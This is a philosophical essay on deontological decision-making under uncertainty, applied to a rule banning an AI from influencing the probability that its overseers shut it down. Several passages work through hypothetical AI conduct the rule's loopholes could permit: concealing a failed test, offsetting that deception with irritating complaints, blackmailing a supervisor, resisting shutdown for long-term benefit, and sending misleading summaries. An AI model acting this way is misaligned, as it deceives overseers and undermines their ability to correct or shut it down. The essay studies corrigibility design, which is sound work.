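Another defence of thresholds came out of a dispute over an example in Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody can be sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would forbid shooting him if he is doing it by accident. An absolutist who accepts a threshold could allow the shot if he is very probably doing it on purpose. Huemer prefers the example of criminal trials because, he points out, many absolutists would disagree with Jackson and Smith's assumption.

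The problem arises with two skiers. Suppose the absolutist may not shoot if the probability of killing an innocent person exceeds 0.05. Each skier threatens a different group and has an independent 0.04 probability of being innocent. She may shoot either one alone, but she may not shoot both, because the probability that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 0.08.

In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that the dilemma disappears if the rule against killing is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the 0.04 probability that he is an innocent victim. Nobody faces the 0.08 probability, so nobody can object to it, and the absolutist may shoot both.

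Huemer rejects a view of this kind. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war in several ways, where the threshold for the risk to any one innocent person is 10 per cent. The soldier could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant. Or he could let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants. The second plan exposes each inhabitant to only a 10 per cent risk, so on this view he should choose it. This is a strong objection to a rule based only on each person's risk, though a defender could add a separate rule about the number of victims.

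The reply may work for skiers, but it doesn't help with shutdown. It depends on the risks falling on different people, whereas the AI's actions all affect the same decision by the same overseers. Even if we assess risks person by person, we have to add up the risks to each person. Ten actions that each lower the shutdown probability by 0.01 would together lower it by 0.10, as much as concealing the failed test lowers it relative to the forecast.

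### Filtering, rounding and negligible risks

Before he applied absolutism to AI, Barrington addressed the general problem in his master's thesis, *Deontological decision theory* (2022), which proposes a method called filtered maximisation. The agent scores each possible outcome by how badly it violates her duties, weights the scores by their probabilities, and rejects any action whose expected score is too low. She then chooses the most valuable remaining action. In his example, killing someone scores −10 million and the limit is −1,000, so no benefit can justify a probability of killing above 1 in 10,000. Driving to work in a safe car, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, has an expected score of −10 and is allowed.

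Unlike Lee-Stronach's official, Barrington's driver never treats a small risk as zero. When he compares the actions that have passed the filter, the chance of killing someone still counts against each one, so he would use an even safer car if it cost no more. An agent who had rounded both risks down to zero would see no difference between the cars.

Barrington also shows that ignoring improbable outcomes can make a decision depend on irrelevant details. He imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles and ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 probability of going astray. If Boris's does, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside, so he must take the danger into account and not fire. Doris's has a 0.002 probability of hitting a building with 99 civilians inside and a 0.002 probability of hitting one with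 101, so she ignores both outcomes and fires. An AI that ignored improbable ways of influencing its overseers could make the same mistake by dividing one more probable outcome into many improbable ones.

Barrington doesn't say what an agent should do when every available action fails the filter's test, or explain why this can't happen. The strict influence ban produces this situation when the forecast is the baseline.

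Barrington's later model, in *Absolutist AI*, avoids the gap by rounding. The agent calculates how seriously each action can be expected to violate her duties, rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some number *n*, and chooses between tied actions by their value. Because she compares actions instead of rejecting them, at least one always comes out best. Barrington notices that she could try to evade her duties by dividing a killing into a series of acts, each with only a small probability of causing the death. He suggests rounding more finely once she has taken some risk, which leaves less room for further risk.

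Martin Smith starts from Lee-Stronach's approach and looks for a better way to say which risks are negligible. He imagines someone who wants to give a friend a painkiller from a pile of ten million identical pills, one of which is poisoned. If risks below one in five million are negligible, she may hand over a pill. If ten of the pills are poisoned, the chance of a death is one in a million, which is too high. But if she counts each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only one in ten million, and she may ignore them all. As with Boris and Doris, the answer depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities.

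Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. The agent ignores sufficiently abnormal outcomes and uses probabilities for the rest. Lee-Stronach removes negligible possibilities from the agent's model in advance, but Smith keeps them in the model and discounts them only when the agent makes the decision, so new evidence can make them count again. In the Friday review, for example, the AI might have to reconsider a passing mention of payments that it had treated as irrelevant to shutdown if it learned that one of its overseers was especially worried about the payments system.

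### How much would a tolerance help the AI?

The simplest way to apply these ideas to the influence ban is to allow any action whose shift is within some tolerance. With the forecast as the baseline, a tolerance of 0.05 permits only the plain report. A tolerance of 0.07 also permits the repair, which the AI can then choose because it is more valuable. Doing nothing and concealing the test remain forbidden, so this version gives the right answer.

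If the null action is the baseline, the tolerance must be at least 0.20 to permit the report and at least 0.24 to permit the repair. A rule that lets the AI lower its shutdown probability by 24 percentage points is hardly a ban on influence. A tolerance of 0.24 is also close to 0.28, which would permit concealment.

Rounding gives a similar result. Barrington rounds expected violations of duty, and this example adapts his method to shifts. Suppose the AI measures shifts from the forecast, rounds them to the nearest 0.15 and prefers the smallest. The report's shift of −0.02 and the repair's shift of −0.06 both become zero, while concealment becomes −0.15 and doing nothing becomes +0.15. The report and the repair tie, and the AI picks the repair for its value. If it rounded to the nearest 0.10, the repair's shift would become −0.10 and the plain report would win, however valuable the repair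 was. If it rounded to the nearest 0.25, concealment would join the tie. Only rounding units between 0.12 and 0.20 let the AI make the repair while excluding concealment from the tie. Designers would find it hard to choose a unit in that range, because they would already need to know how their own reactions would vary with everything the AI might do.

A tolerance can handle tiny chaotic effects. If reordering a calculation on Monday changes the chance of a shutdown next month by one in a billion, a tolerance of 0.07 easily covers the change, and so would one a thousand times smaller. But if every chance is 0 or 1, any action that changes whether the shutdown happens shifts its probability by 1, which no useful tolerance would cover. The tolerance therefore has to apply to a probability that doesn't take every fact into account, such as the AI's credence.

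Measuring the shift from the overseers' forecast doesn't deal with the influence an AI has by doing its job well. Suppose the AI discovers that the fault is much worse than anyone thought and would have erased thousands of customers' records next month. The overseers' forecast is still 0.12, because they made it before this discovery. When they read about the repair, they are so relieved that the shutdown probability falls to 0.01. The shift is −0.11 from the forecast, or −0.29 from the null action. Both are larger than the 0.10 shift the AI would produce by concealing the failed test, so any tolerance that permits the repair also permits concealment. Rounding can't separate them either, since any unit large enough to round 0.11 down to zero also rounds 0.10 down to zero.

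Smith's account of negligible risks wouldn't change this. An AI could ignore the chance that slightly warming a processor leads to a storm that keeps an overseer away, because such a chain of events would be highly abnormal. But people normally feel reassured when a system they supervise fixes a serious fault and tells them about it. This influence isn't small, and because it is normal, it isn't negligible by Smith's standard.

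With a tolerance of 0.07, the AI would have to leave the serious fault alone or repair it badly enough that the overseers were only moderately pleased.

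## Does the argument that deontologists must do as little as possible apply to the AI?

A strict ban leaves the AI nothing useful to do mainly because its overseers react to its work, and the AI can foresee many of those reactions. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019; final version 2021) reaches a similar result for people from effects that nobody can foresee. Deontologists hold that an act can be wrong even if it does more good than harm. MacAskill and Mogensen claim that ordinary deontological principles imply that people must do as little as possible. They consider this absurd, so they conclude that deontologists have to give something up.

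### The premises

The argument starts from the large indirect effects of everyday acts. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child later that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. The trip has then changed who exists, and its effects include everything the new person does, including her influence on later conceptions. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably altered a conception once it has affected 700,000 days of people's lives, or about 24 lifetimes. Not every drive alters a conception, but each carries a significant risk of doing so, which is enough for their argument.

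The argument does not depend on chaotic effects such as those in the weather. A footnote calls chaos theory a red herring, partly because chaotic systems often keep a stable overall pattern while the details vary. The philosopher Howard Nye drew similar conclusions from chaos theory in 2014.

The next premise is that these effects include both harms and benefits, in unknown proportion. According to figures in the paper, the average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, or roughly one fatal accident for every hundred motorists. If a trip to the supermarket eventually leads to the birth of a hundred future motorists, we can expect about one of them to have a fatal accident. But the hundred motorists who would have been born instead would also have had about one. The driver has no reason to think that the trip causes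 more deaths than it prevents, or fewer.

The argument then relies mainly on two moral principles. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing the same harm. The harm-benefit asymmetry holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide a benefit of the same size. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the need for both with a case from Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, but can reach them only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think she must stop. The doctrine of doing and allowing doesn't fully explain this, because driving on would kill one person but also actively save five. We need the harm-benefit asymmetry to explain why the rescue doesn't make up for the killing.

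MacAskill and Mogensen also imagine a sealed box containing two enchanted dice with an unknown number of sides. Shaking the box earns you a dollar and rolls the dice. A total below the average saves a life, and any other total kills someone. Deontologists should refuse to shake the box, because for them a chance of saving a life doesn't offset a chance of killing someone. MacAskill and Mogensen think going out for groceries is much the same gamble.

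The argument holds that staying at home is safer because someone who sits still only allows whatever follows, and allowing harm is less bad than causing it. It also requires that benefits we cause not count for more than benefits we allow, since otherwise the two differences might cancel. Suppose you can use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or leave it for somebody else who can save five with it. You should obviously leave it. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that we have no stronger reason to benefit people ourselves than to let others benefit them.

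The paper argues in prose, but a simple formula shows how the premises combine. Let *h* be the unforeseeable harm to expect and *b* the unforeseeable benefit, both the same whether you go out or stay in. Let a harm that you cause count *k* times as much as one that you allow, where *k* is greater than 1. Then

staying in scores *b* − *h*,

going out scores *b* − *kh*,

and going out is worse by (*k* − 1)*h*. If each option leads to 100 deaths and 100 rescues, and *k* is 10, staying in scores 0 and going out scores −900. Groceries can't make up for that. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that even saving a child's life wouldn't, because the child's later actions and descendants will have enormous unforeseeable effects of their own. You could avoid the problem by moving into a sealed bomb shelter, where you could be as busy as you liked, but you would have to buy it, travel there and stock it first.

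### Excuses that the paper rejects

MacAskill and Mogensen consider several ways for a deontologist to deny responsibility for such distant harms. One is to ignore any effect whose probability falls below a fixed threshold. But then if you could ignore a tiny risk of killing one person, you could also ignore the same risk of killing a million, which seems absurd.

Another response is to deny that you do harm when the harm results from someone else's free choice. They object with the case of an arms dealer who can sell weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will murder civilians with them and that a competitor will make the sale if he doesn't. The sale still seems wrong, even though the deaths would result from the dictator's free choice.

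Perhaps the causal chain is too complicated. To test this, they imagine a magician's box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody in the theatre understands. If you press its button, a person in the front row will die. You would clearly be killing her, however little you know about the mechanisms. This seems right, but you know who will die and that pressing the button makes her death more likely. The driver on the way to the supermarket knows neither of these things about anyone.

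Another objection is that people who owe their existence to your trip can't complain that it harmed them, since without it they would never have lived. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that their argument concerns the harm these people do to others. They think it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected also owed their existence to the trip.

### The way out that the paper recommends

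A deontologist who accepts all this may still act to improve the very long run, for example by reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic. Such an act promises an extra benefit, Δ, that staying in doesn't, and under the formula it is permissible once Δ is larger than (*k* − 1)*h*. In *Summary*, an account of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Southan says this requires that large enough benefits can make up for harms you do, and that tireless work for the long-term future is the only reliable source of such benefits.

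The second claim makes the way out extremely demanding, because it permits hardly anything else. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this and point out that consequentialism, which judges acts entirely by their consequences, makes the same demand. They have never considered demandingness a strong objection to consequentialism.

The way out may also fail, because work that makes a long future more likely also makes long futures full of suffering more likely. Someone who helps cause that suffering must multiply it by *k* too, so if the asymmetry is strong, even preventing extinction could score worse than staying at home.

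### Which premise should a deontologist deny?

The good effects of ordinary acts may outweigh the bad by enough to justify them. As D'Alessandro retells the argument in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, acts that change who exists are wrong because their benefits are unlikely to vastly exceed their harms. But most people live for decades and suffer severely for only a small part of that time, so the benefits might exceed the harms by a wide margin. D'Alessandro also notes that the argument's conclusion implies that having children is wrong, and shows how a strong asymmetry between harms and benefits can imply this directly. A deontologist who is confident that having children is permissible could infer that the asymmetry is fairly weak.

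This reply fails against the original argument, where the size of *b* makes no difference because the person who stays in allows the same benefits that the person who goes out causes. A smaller *k* would help, but *h* is so large that *k* would have to be extremely close to 1 for groceries to outweigh (*k* − 1)*h*. A deontologist with such a *k* could hardly explain why the driver must not run over one person to save five.

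In the blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2021) passes on a different reply, suggested by David O'Brien, which limits the special prohibition to harms that we intend or use as a means. This is the doctrine of double effect. Someone who drives to the supermarket neither intends the distant deaths nor uses them as a means, so those deaths would count no more than other bad effects, and the argument would fail. But Chappell points out that the driver on the narrow path doesn't intend to kill anyone either, so deontologists would need some other reason why she must stop. He also notes that Nye's paper contains arguments against this reply.

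Chappell suspects that deontological intuitions mostly depend on how vivid a harm is. A person under the wheels of a car is more vivid than an unknown victim in two hundred years. If that explains why the argument sounds absurd, it does little to help deontologists, since vividness is a poor reason for counting one death more than another.

The best reply comes from Unruh (2023), who argues in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* that causing harm is no worse than allowing it if the act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. For such acts, *k* in the formula becomes 1, so the difference between going out and staying in disappears. D'Alessandro thinks this is the right answer.

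In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, the doctoral thesis in which she first developed the reply, Unruh (2020) explains why two simpler replies don't work. Deontologists can't say that the harms are too remote to count, because we know that some will occur, even if we don't know when or to whom. Someone who tips a chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous, can't excuse herself by saying that she doesn't know who will drink from it. Nor can deontologists rely on a general permission to take small risks, such as the risk of explosion when we light a gas oven, because the risk here isn't small: according to the argument, an ordinary life is almost certain to cause serious harm.

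Her own solution rests on a case about a rock on the railing of a motorway bridge. If Ann puts the rock there, she endangers the drivers below. But suppose a rock is already there, about to fall, and she swaps it for an identical one that is just as likely to fall at some other moment. If the new rock kills somebody, Ann has caused the death, and the victim may be someone the old rock would have missed. But before the rock falls, the swap has not increased any driver's risk. Unruh thinks that everyday acts resemble the swap. For any particular person two hundred years from now, a trip to the supermarket today is as likely to prevent that person's early death as to cause it.

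MacAskill and Mogensen had anticipated such a reply and answered it with a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose computer will make it run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save more patients inside. Everybody in town is safer with it, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh responds that the prohibition applies to each kind of harm separately, and that compensating for a harm doesn't undo it. The ambulance makes people more likely to be run over, even if it saves more of them afterwards, whereas the supermarket trip doesn't make any particular kind of harm more likely for anybody.

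The arms dealer is a harder case for Unruh. His customers' victims face the same risk whether he sells or not, because a competitor would sell the arms if he didn't, so her principle gives him no special reason to refuse. Unruh can say that the sale is wrong for another reason, such as his knowing part in the dictator's crimes. The supermarket driver isn't knowingly taking part in anyone's crimes. Her reply therefore defeats the argument, provided the driver has no more reason to expect harm from going out than from staying in.

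### From harm to shutdown

D'Alessandro applies the argument to an AI that follows deontological rules about harming people. He warns that, instead of doing as little as possible, such an AI might try to stop its users if it expected them to make it help create vast numbers of new people and regarded that as a terrible wrong. Neither he nor the others consider a duty not to interfere with shutdown. The following adaptation, which is not theirs, replaces harms with reductions in the shutdown probability and benefits with increases in it.

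Suppose the chance of a shutdown next month is 0.10 and the AI is about to reorder a calculation. Through an unforeseeable chain of events, this will either raise the chance to 0.14 or lower it to 0.06. The AI thinks both outcomes are equally likely. Whether it may go ahead depends on what counts under the rule.

| What the rule counts | Expected violation |
|---|---|
| The net shift | (0.5 × 0.04) − (0.5 × 0.04) = 0 |
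| Reductions only, with no credit for increases | 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 |
| Every interference, in either direction | (0.5 × 0.04) + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.04 |

A rule about the net shift permits the reordering, but the reordering violates the other two rules. Almost anything else the AI does could also have unforeseeable effects of this kind, so those two rules forbid almost everything, at least if inaction counts as no interference.

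The choice between chance and credence largely determines whether the rule offsets increases in shutdown probability against reductions. The AI's credence in shutdown is the average of 0.14 and 0.06, which is 0.10, so it hasn't changed. A ban on shifting credence therefore applies to the net change, and only a ban on shifting chance can treat increases and reductions separately. The strict ban on shifting chance is then worse for the AI than a risk of violation, because the AI knows it will break the rule but not whether it will raise or lower the chance.

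Counting only reductions has a further drawback if the AI also tries to limit its future violations. After fifty actions like this one, the expected reductions add up to 1.00, and the total keeps growing for as long as the AI runs because increases don't offset it. The AI could stop this growth by getting itself shut down today, since provoking a shutdown only raises the shutdown probability, which this rule doesn't count. D'Alessandro's worry about an AI that acts now to avoid its own future wrongs would then apply to shutdown as well, though here the AI would remove itself instead of the people.

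Unruh's reply supports counting the net shift, and it fits shutdown rather well. In the ambulance case she has to keep two kinds of harm apart, but here the increase and the reduction concern the same event, so it is natural to let them cancel. However, cancelling also permits something that the ban should exclude. Suppose that in the Friday review the AI conceals the failed test, which would lower the shutdown probability from the forecast of 0.12 to 0.02. It also fills its report with complaints that annoy the overseers just enough to bring the probability back to 0.12. The net shift is zero, yet the AI has deceived the overseers. Unruh's thesis allows a polluter to release extra waste if she filters out the same amount at the same moment, since nobody then faces a greater risk at any time. That is reasonable for waste, but the complaints do not correct the overseers' false belief about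 the test.

A rule that counts every interference paralyses the AI, but one that counts only the net shift permits deception if the AI deliberately offsets its effect. Designers could let unforeseeable effects cancel out while counting each foreseeable one separately. This would allow the reordering and forbid the concealed test, but it would still forbid the accurate report, because the AI can foresee that the report will reassure the overseers. Neither the paralysis argument nor Unruh's answer to it addresses this problem, since both concern effects whose direction nobody can predict.

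### Is doing nothing innocent?

The original argument recommends sitting still because a person who sits still usually only allows what happens. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that this isn't always so. In a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay where you are, you don't merely allow her to die.

Bennett's own theory explains this by looking for the least we need to know about a person's behaviour to explain the outcome. She made the outcome happen if that fact rules out most of the ways she could have moved, and allowed it if it rules out few of them. Lying still on someone's chest rules out nearly everything else you could have done, so by this test you kill her. In another case, Henry lies daydreaming in a sealed room where dust will settle, complete a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill,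 but only if Henry doesn't stir. Bennett's test implies that Henry kills Bill, which many philosophers find hard to believe. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what makes the earthquake case special. They maintain that inactivity counts as allowing by default, and that if deontologists didn't have to sit still, they would probably have to do something almost as unappealing, like following every impulse and never making a plan.

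By Bennett's test, an AI's silence can either make a shutdown happen or merely allow it. Suppose the overseers shut the AI down because they didn't get a usable report. Nearly anything the AI could have sent instead, including gibberish, would have had the same result, so the AI allowed the shutdown. But if an engineer switches off any system that goes completely silent, then almost any output would have kept the AI running, so its silence made the shutdown happen.

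The influence ban ignores the distinction between causing a shutdown and allowing it. In the Friday review, the shutdown probability for doing nothing is the same under either description. Inaction complies with the ban only when the designers choose it as the baseline. Moral philosophers have a theory of why inaction deserves special treatment, but that treatment is harder to justify in the AI's case, because the overseers deployed the AI to do something and are watching to see whether it does. D'Alessandro similarly observes that if an AI disregards many of its users' requests for moral reasons, they will probably replace it.

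In some jobs, an AI can do nothing and barely shift its shutdown probability. An AI that watches a pipeline and reports only leaks may say nothing for months, and its overseers would take that as a sign that everything is fine. Their forecast of a shutdown might be 0.10, and the shutdown probability after another silent week would also be about 0.10, so doing nothing would have a shift close to zero with either baseline. But when the AI found a leak, reporting it would show the overseers how useful the AI was and lower the shutdown probability. The ban would therefore forbid the AI from reporting the leak, which is what the overseers installed it to do.

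### What long-term benefits can't excuse

An AI under the influence ban cannot use MacAskill and Mogensen's way of avoiding paralysis. Deontologists can use it because they let a large enough Δ outweigh (*k* − 1)*h*, but the ban has lexical priority, so no Δ is large enough.

A finite penalty would make the way out available again, but an AI that expected to do immense good over centuries could then justify almost any interference with its overseers. The way out leads a person to a very demanding life of work for posterity, but it would give an AI a reason to resist shutdown.

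The adaptation is weakest where it replaces harms with reductions in the shutdown probability. Deontologists think we need a strong justification for causing a harm because a harm is bad for someone. But influencing a decision need not be bad for anyone or wrong anyone. When an accurate report reassures the overseers, for example, it helps them make a better decision. If they have asked for the report, the AI is more likely to wrong them by withholding it than by providing it.

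There is still a case for treating reductions in the probability of shutdown as worse than increases. If the overseers fail to shut down a dangerous AI, it may do lasting damage, whereas if they needlessly shut down a safe one, they can usually restart it. But this is a reason to avoid making *needed* shutdowns less likely, and the overseers often rely on the AI's own reports to find out whether a shutdown is needed.

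## Does it help to count only foreseeable effects?

One way to avoid the paralysis is to ignore effects the AI can't predict. Under this version of the influence ban, the shutdown probability is the AI's credence that it will be shut down, and an action is permissible if it doesn't shift that credence. The AI may then reorder a calculation even if doing so eventually leads to a storm that keeps a sceptical overseer at home, because none of its evidence linked the reordering to a higher or lower probability of shutdown.

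"Foreseeable" covers more than the word suggests. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) counts an effect as foreseeable if we have clear overall reason to think it more likely on one course of action than on another, even if it is very unlikely on both. If an AI puts its chance of being shut down at 0.100 without a reassuring sentence and 0.099 with one, the sentence has a foreseeable effect, even though the overseers would almost certainly make the same decision either way.

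The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses a case from Frank Jackson to explain why evidence should matter. Jill, a doctor, can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A would relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. If a full cure scores 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, drug A has an expected score of 90 and the others 0 each. She should prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the others would do better. A rule to prescribe whichever drug is actually best would be no use to her because she can't tell which one that is, and a ban on shifting the *chance* of shutdown is no use to an AI for the same reason.

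### Why it works for chaotic effects

Suppose the overseers assume that the AI will send a plain report on Friday, so their forecast equals the shutdown probability after such a report, 0.10. The AI again has to choose whether to open with "One test failed" or "I have repaired a fault". Its evidence doesn't favour either wording, but it knows that some chain of accidents might make the wording matter. Its credences could look like this.

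| What would happen | Credence |
|---|---|
| Shutdown after either wording | 0.01 |
| Shutdown after the first wording only | 0.09 |
| Shutdown after the second wording only | 0.09 |
| No shutdown after either wording | 0.81 |

The AI's credence in shutdown is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 for both wordings, so neither has a shift. Yet it thinks there is an 18 per cent probability that its choice of wording will decide whether the overseers shut it down. The shift is zero only because the two middle rows are equal, and it would still be zero if each were 0.0009 or 0.4.

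Helping an old lady across the road might lead, by a long series of accidents, to an additional murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. Greaves argues that for every such story there is an equally plausible one in which the dictator comes to power because nobody helped her, and that we should give both the same credence.

### Lenman's objection

Greaves was answering the philosopher James Lenman, who in 2000 used unforeseeable effects to attack consequentialism. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his premises, which resemble the starting point of the paralysis argument. Lenman holds that a great many acts, even trivial ones, affect who will exist, and that the results are massive and inscrutable. The consequences we can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean". If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we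 seem to have almost no idea which acts are right.

Greaves rejects two reasons consequentialists have given for ignoring distant effects. J. J. C. Smart thought these effects fade like ripples on a pond, but Greaves replies that an act probably changes the identities of more people in each later generation. Others expect the good and bad effects to cancel out, which she answers with the mathematics of random walks. If someone repeatedly tosses a coin, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, their average distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of tosses, from about 8 steps after 100 tosses to about 80 after 10,000. Unforeseen effects that are randomly good or bad will likewise leave a large total, and we have no idea whether it will be good or bad.

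An AI's chaotic effects on its chance of being shut down cancel out in expectation, which is all that a ban on shifting credence requires. But it would be a mistake to defend the AI by claiming that these effects actually cancel out, because although the chance stays between 0 and 1, nothing brings it back to where it would otherwise have been.

The forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, which shares its title with Lenman's article, summarizes this reply: saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, and our ignorance of the long term doesn't change that. Lenman objects that the reply depends on a principle of indifference, under which we should give equal credence to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. Applying that principle without restriction leads to contradictions. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book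 with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. Your credence that the cover is red should be 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if you divide them into ten colours.

Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle of indifference is false but thinks that some restricted version must be true, though nobody has stated it exactly. Without one, we couldn't criticise somebody who has no information about a coin but is 90 per cent sure it will land heads. Medical statistics often start from a similar neutral assumption, so anyone who gave up indifference entirely would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about a test result. The escape from paralysis also needs such a principle, because without it an AI could arbitrarily decide that the first wording was riskier and see a shift in shutdown probability that its evidence doesn't support.

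This answer works well for the reordered calculation but less well for the two wordings. People react to the first words they read, so an AI that has learned from human writing would have at least a slight reason to think that opening with bad news is riskier. If its credences were 0.101 and 0.099 instead of 0.10 and 0.10, the strict ban would forbid both reports. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (Yim 2019) argues that Greaves's separation of the harmless cases from the difficult ones fails, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it in doubting that true symmetry is the normal case. Exact symmetry is most plausible for actions that no overseer sees. For other actions, counting only foreseeable effects would prevent paralysis only if the ban also tolerated small differences in shutdown probability.

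### Foreseeing that something will happen

"An effect the AI can't predict" is ambiguous. The AI can't predict whether the first wording will cause or prevent its shutdown, but it can predict quite well that its wordings will sometimes change the decision. If it makes the same kind of choice before each of twenty reviews, and the cases are independent, the probability that its wording changes at least one decision is 1 − 0.82²⁰, or about 98 per cent. A rule that counts each interference, in either direction, would still forbid it to write reports, just as the rules that give no credit for increases forbade the reordering.

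So the exemption has to depend on the net shift in credence for a particular decision, not just on whether some effects are unpredictable. Even then, the answer depends on whether we assess a single action or a habit. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) replies to Lenman that certain patterns of action have predictable tendencies even when we can't trace the distant effects of each act. The same is true of small influences on overseers. Suppose ending a report with a friendly line lowers the shutdown probability by 0.005. One AI with one set of overseers might never notice the effect. A developer running 20,000 copies could add the line to half of the reports and would probably detect the difference within a couple of months. If every copy used the line, there would be about a hundred fewer shutdowns a week. Once the developer told the AI about this, adding the line would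 violate the ban, even though its effect on any one review hadn't changed.

### When the evidence points both ways

Greaves calls the symmetrical cases simple cluelessness and thinks they are no problem for anyone. She worries about complex cluelessness, where we have some reasons to think that one act will tend to have much better unforeseeable consequences and other reasons to think the same of the alternative, but it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

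Her example is a charity that distributes bednets to protect children from malaria. Its benefit to the children who survive is well documented. But preventing deaths also affects population size, because survivors have children of their own and parents may have fewer children when child mortality falls. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't symmetrical, so a principle of indifference doesn't justify giving each conclusion a credence of one half.

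An AI could easily face the same difficulty with its overseers. Suppose it has to decide whether to attach a full log of its work to a report. Openness tends to win trust, but long logs contain harmless oddities that can alarm readers who don't know the system well. The AI has no record of how these overseers have reacted to logs.

Greaves suggests representing such a state of mind with imprecise credences, a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, defend this by arguing that any single number would be arbitrary and that limited evidence is compatible with many. Suppose the overseers think the AI is equally likely to attach the log or leave it out, and their forecast is 0.10. The AI's set of probability functions might run between these extremes.

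| Probability function | Shutdown probability with the log | Shutdown probability without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to the log | 0.085 | 0.115 | −0.03 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Least favourable to the log | 0.115 | 0.085 | +0.03 |

Suppose the ban permits an action only if every function in the set shows no shift. It then forbids both attaching the log and leaving it out, because at least one function shows a shift for each. If the ban instead forbids an action only when every function shows a shift, it permits both, since the middle function shows no shift for either. If the set contained only the two extreme functions, this more lenient rule would also forbid both, because every function would show a shift. A tolerance of 0.015 would prevent paralysis under either rule, but only because the range in this example is narrow.

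Greaves allows that orthodox decision theory may be right to require a rational agent to settle on one best estimate. This would not end the AI's paralysis, because a single estimate of the difference in shutdown probability might be −0.004 or +0.011 but would almost never be exactly zero.

Moral philosophers face a similar choice of rules. Greaves considers a restrictive rule, which permits an act only if no probability function in the set ranks an alternative above it, and a liberal rule, which permits an act unless every function ranks the same alternative above it. When the functions disagree about which act is best, the restrictive rule forbids every available act. That makes the AI's decision about whether to attach a log a moral dilemma, but an odd one, since neither option need be abhorrent.

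Greaves finds a third rule more promising. Under this rule, disagreement within the set can leave it indeterminate whether an act is permissible. She thinks this best explains the discomfort people feel about such choices. A donkey between two equally good piles of hay can just pick one, but someone choosing between charities may feel that she is missing an answer. However, the indeterminacy makes the rule unattractive for an AI. The designers chose an absolute ban because they wanted a clear line, and the AI cannot act on a verdict of "neither permitted nor forbidden".

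### The danger of a permissive rule

The remaining option is the liberal rule, also called maximality. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds it plausible and draws an uncomfortable conclusion from it. He argues that the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable, so most comparisons between charities will come out differently under the different probability functions. Kollin and colleagues retell his example of choosing between buying bednets and granting wishes to critically ill children. The bednets look far more effective, but if nobody can say what a larger population would lead to, maximality permits either donation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry as a kind of nihilism in which, in practice, everything is permitted.

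For the influence ban the problem is worse, because attempts at manipulation often have uncertain results. Suppose that concealing the failed test leaves a shutdown probability of 0.02 if the overseers never find out and 0.60 if they do. If *d* is the probability that they find out, the AI's overall credence in shutdown is

0.02(1 − *d*) + 0.60*d* = 0.02 + 0.58*d*.

If an AI can only narrow *d* to between 0.05 and 0.40, its shutdown probability ranges from 0.049 to 0.252. That range includes the 0.10 forecast, so some function in the set shows no shift, and a ban that covers only actions that shift the probability under every function permits the AI to conceal the test. It would permit blackmail on the same grounds if the AI couldn't tell whether the supervisor would give in or report it. The strict rule would rightly forbid concealment and blackmail, but it would also forbid both attaching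 the log and leaving it out.

Designers could instead use a cautious rule and have the AI choose the action whose largest possible shift is smallest. This rule always permits at least one action. The largest possible shift is 0.015 whether the AI attaches the log or omits it, so it could choose between the two on the merits. But the rule favours actions with well-understood effects, even over more honest ones. If the AI knew from long experience that a bland and slightly misleading summary would shift the shutdown probability by exactly 0.01, it would have to send that summary rather than either version of the honest report.

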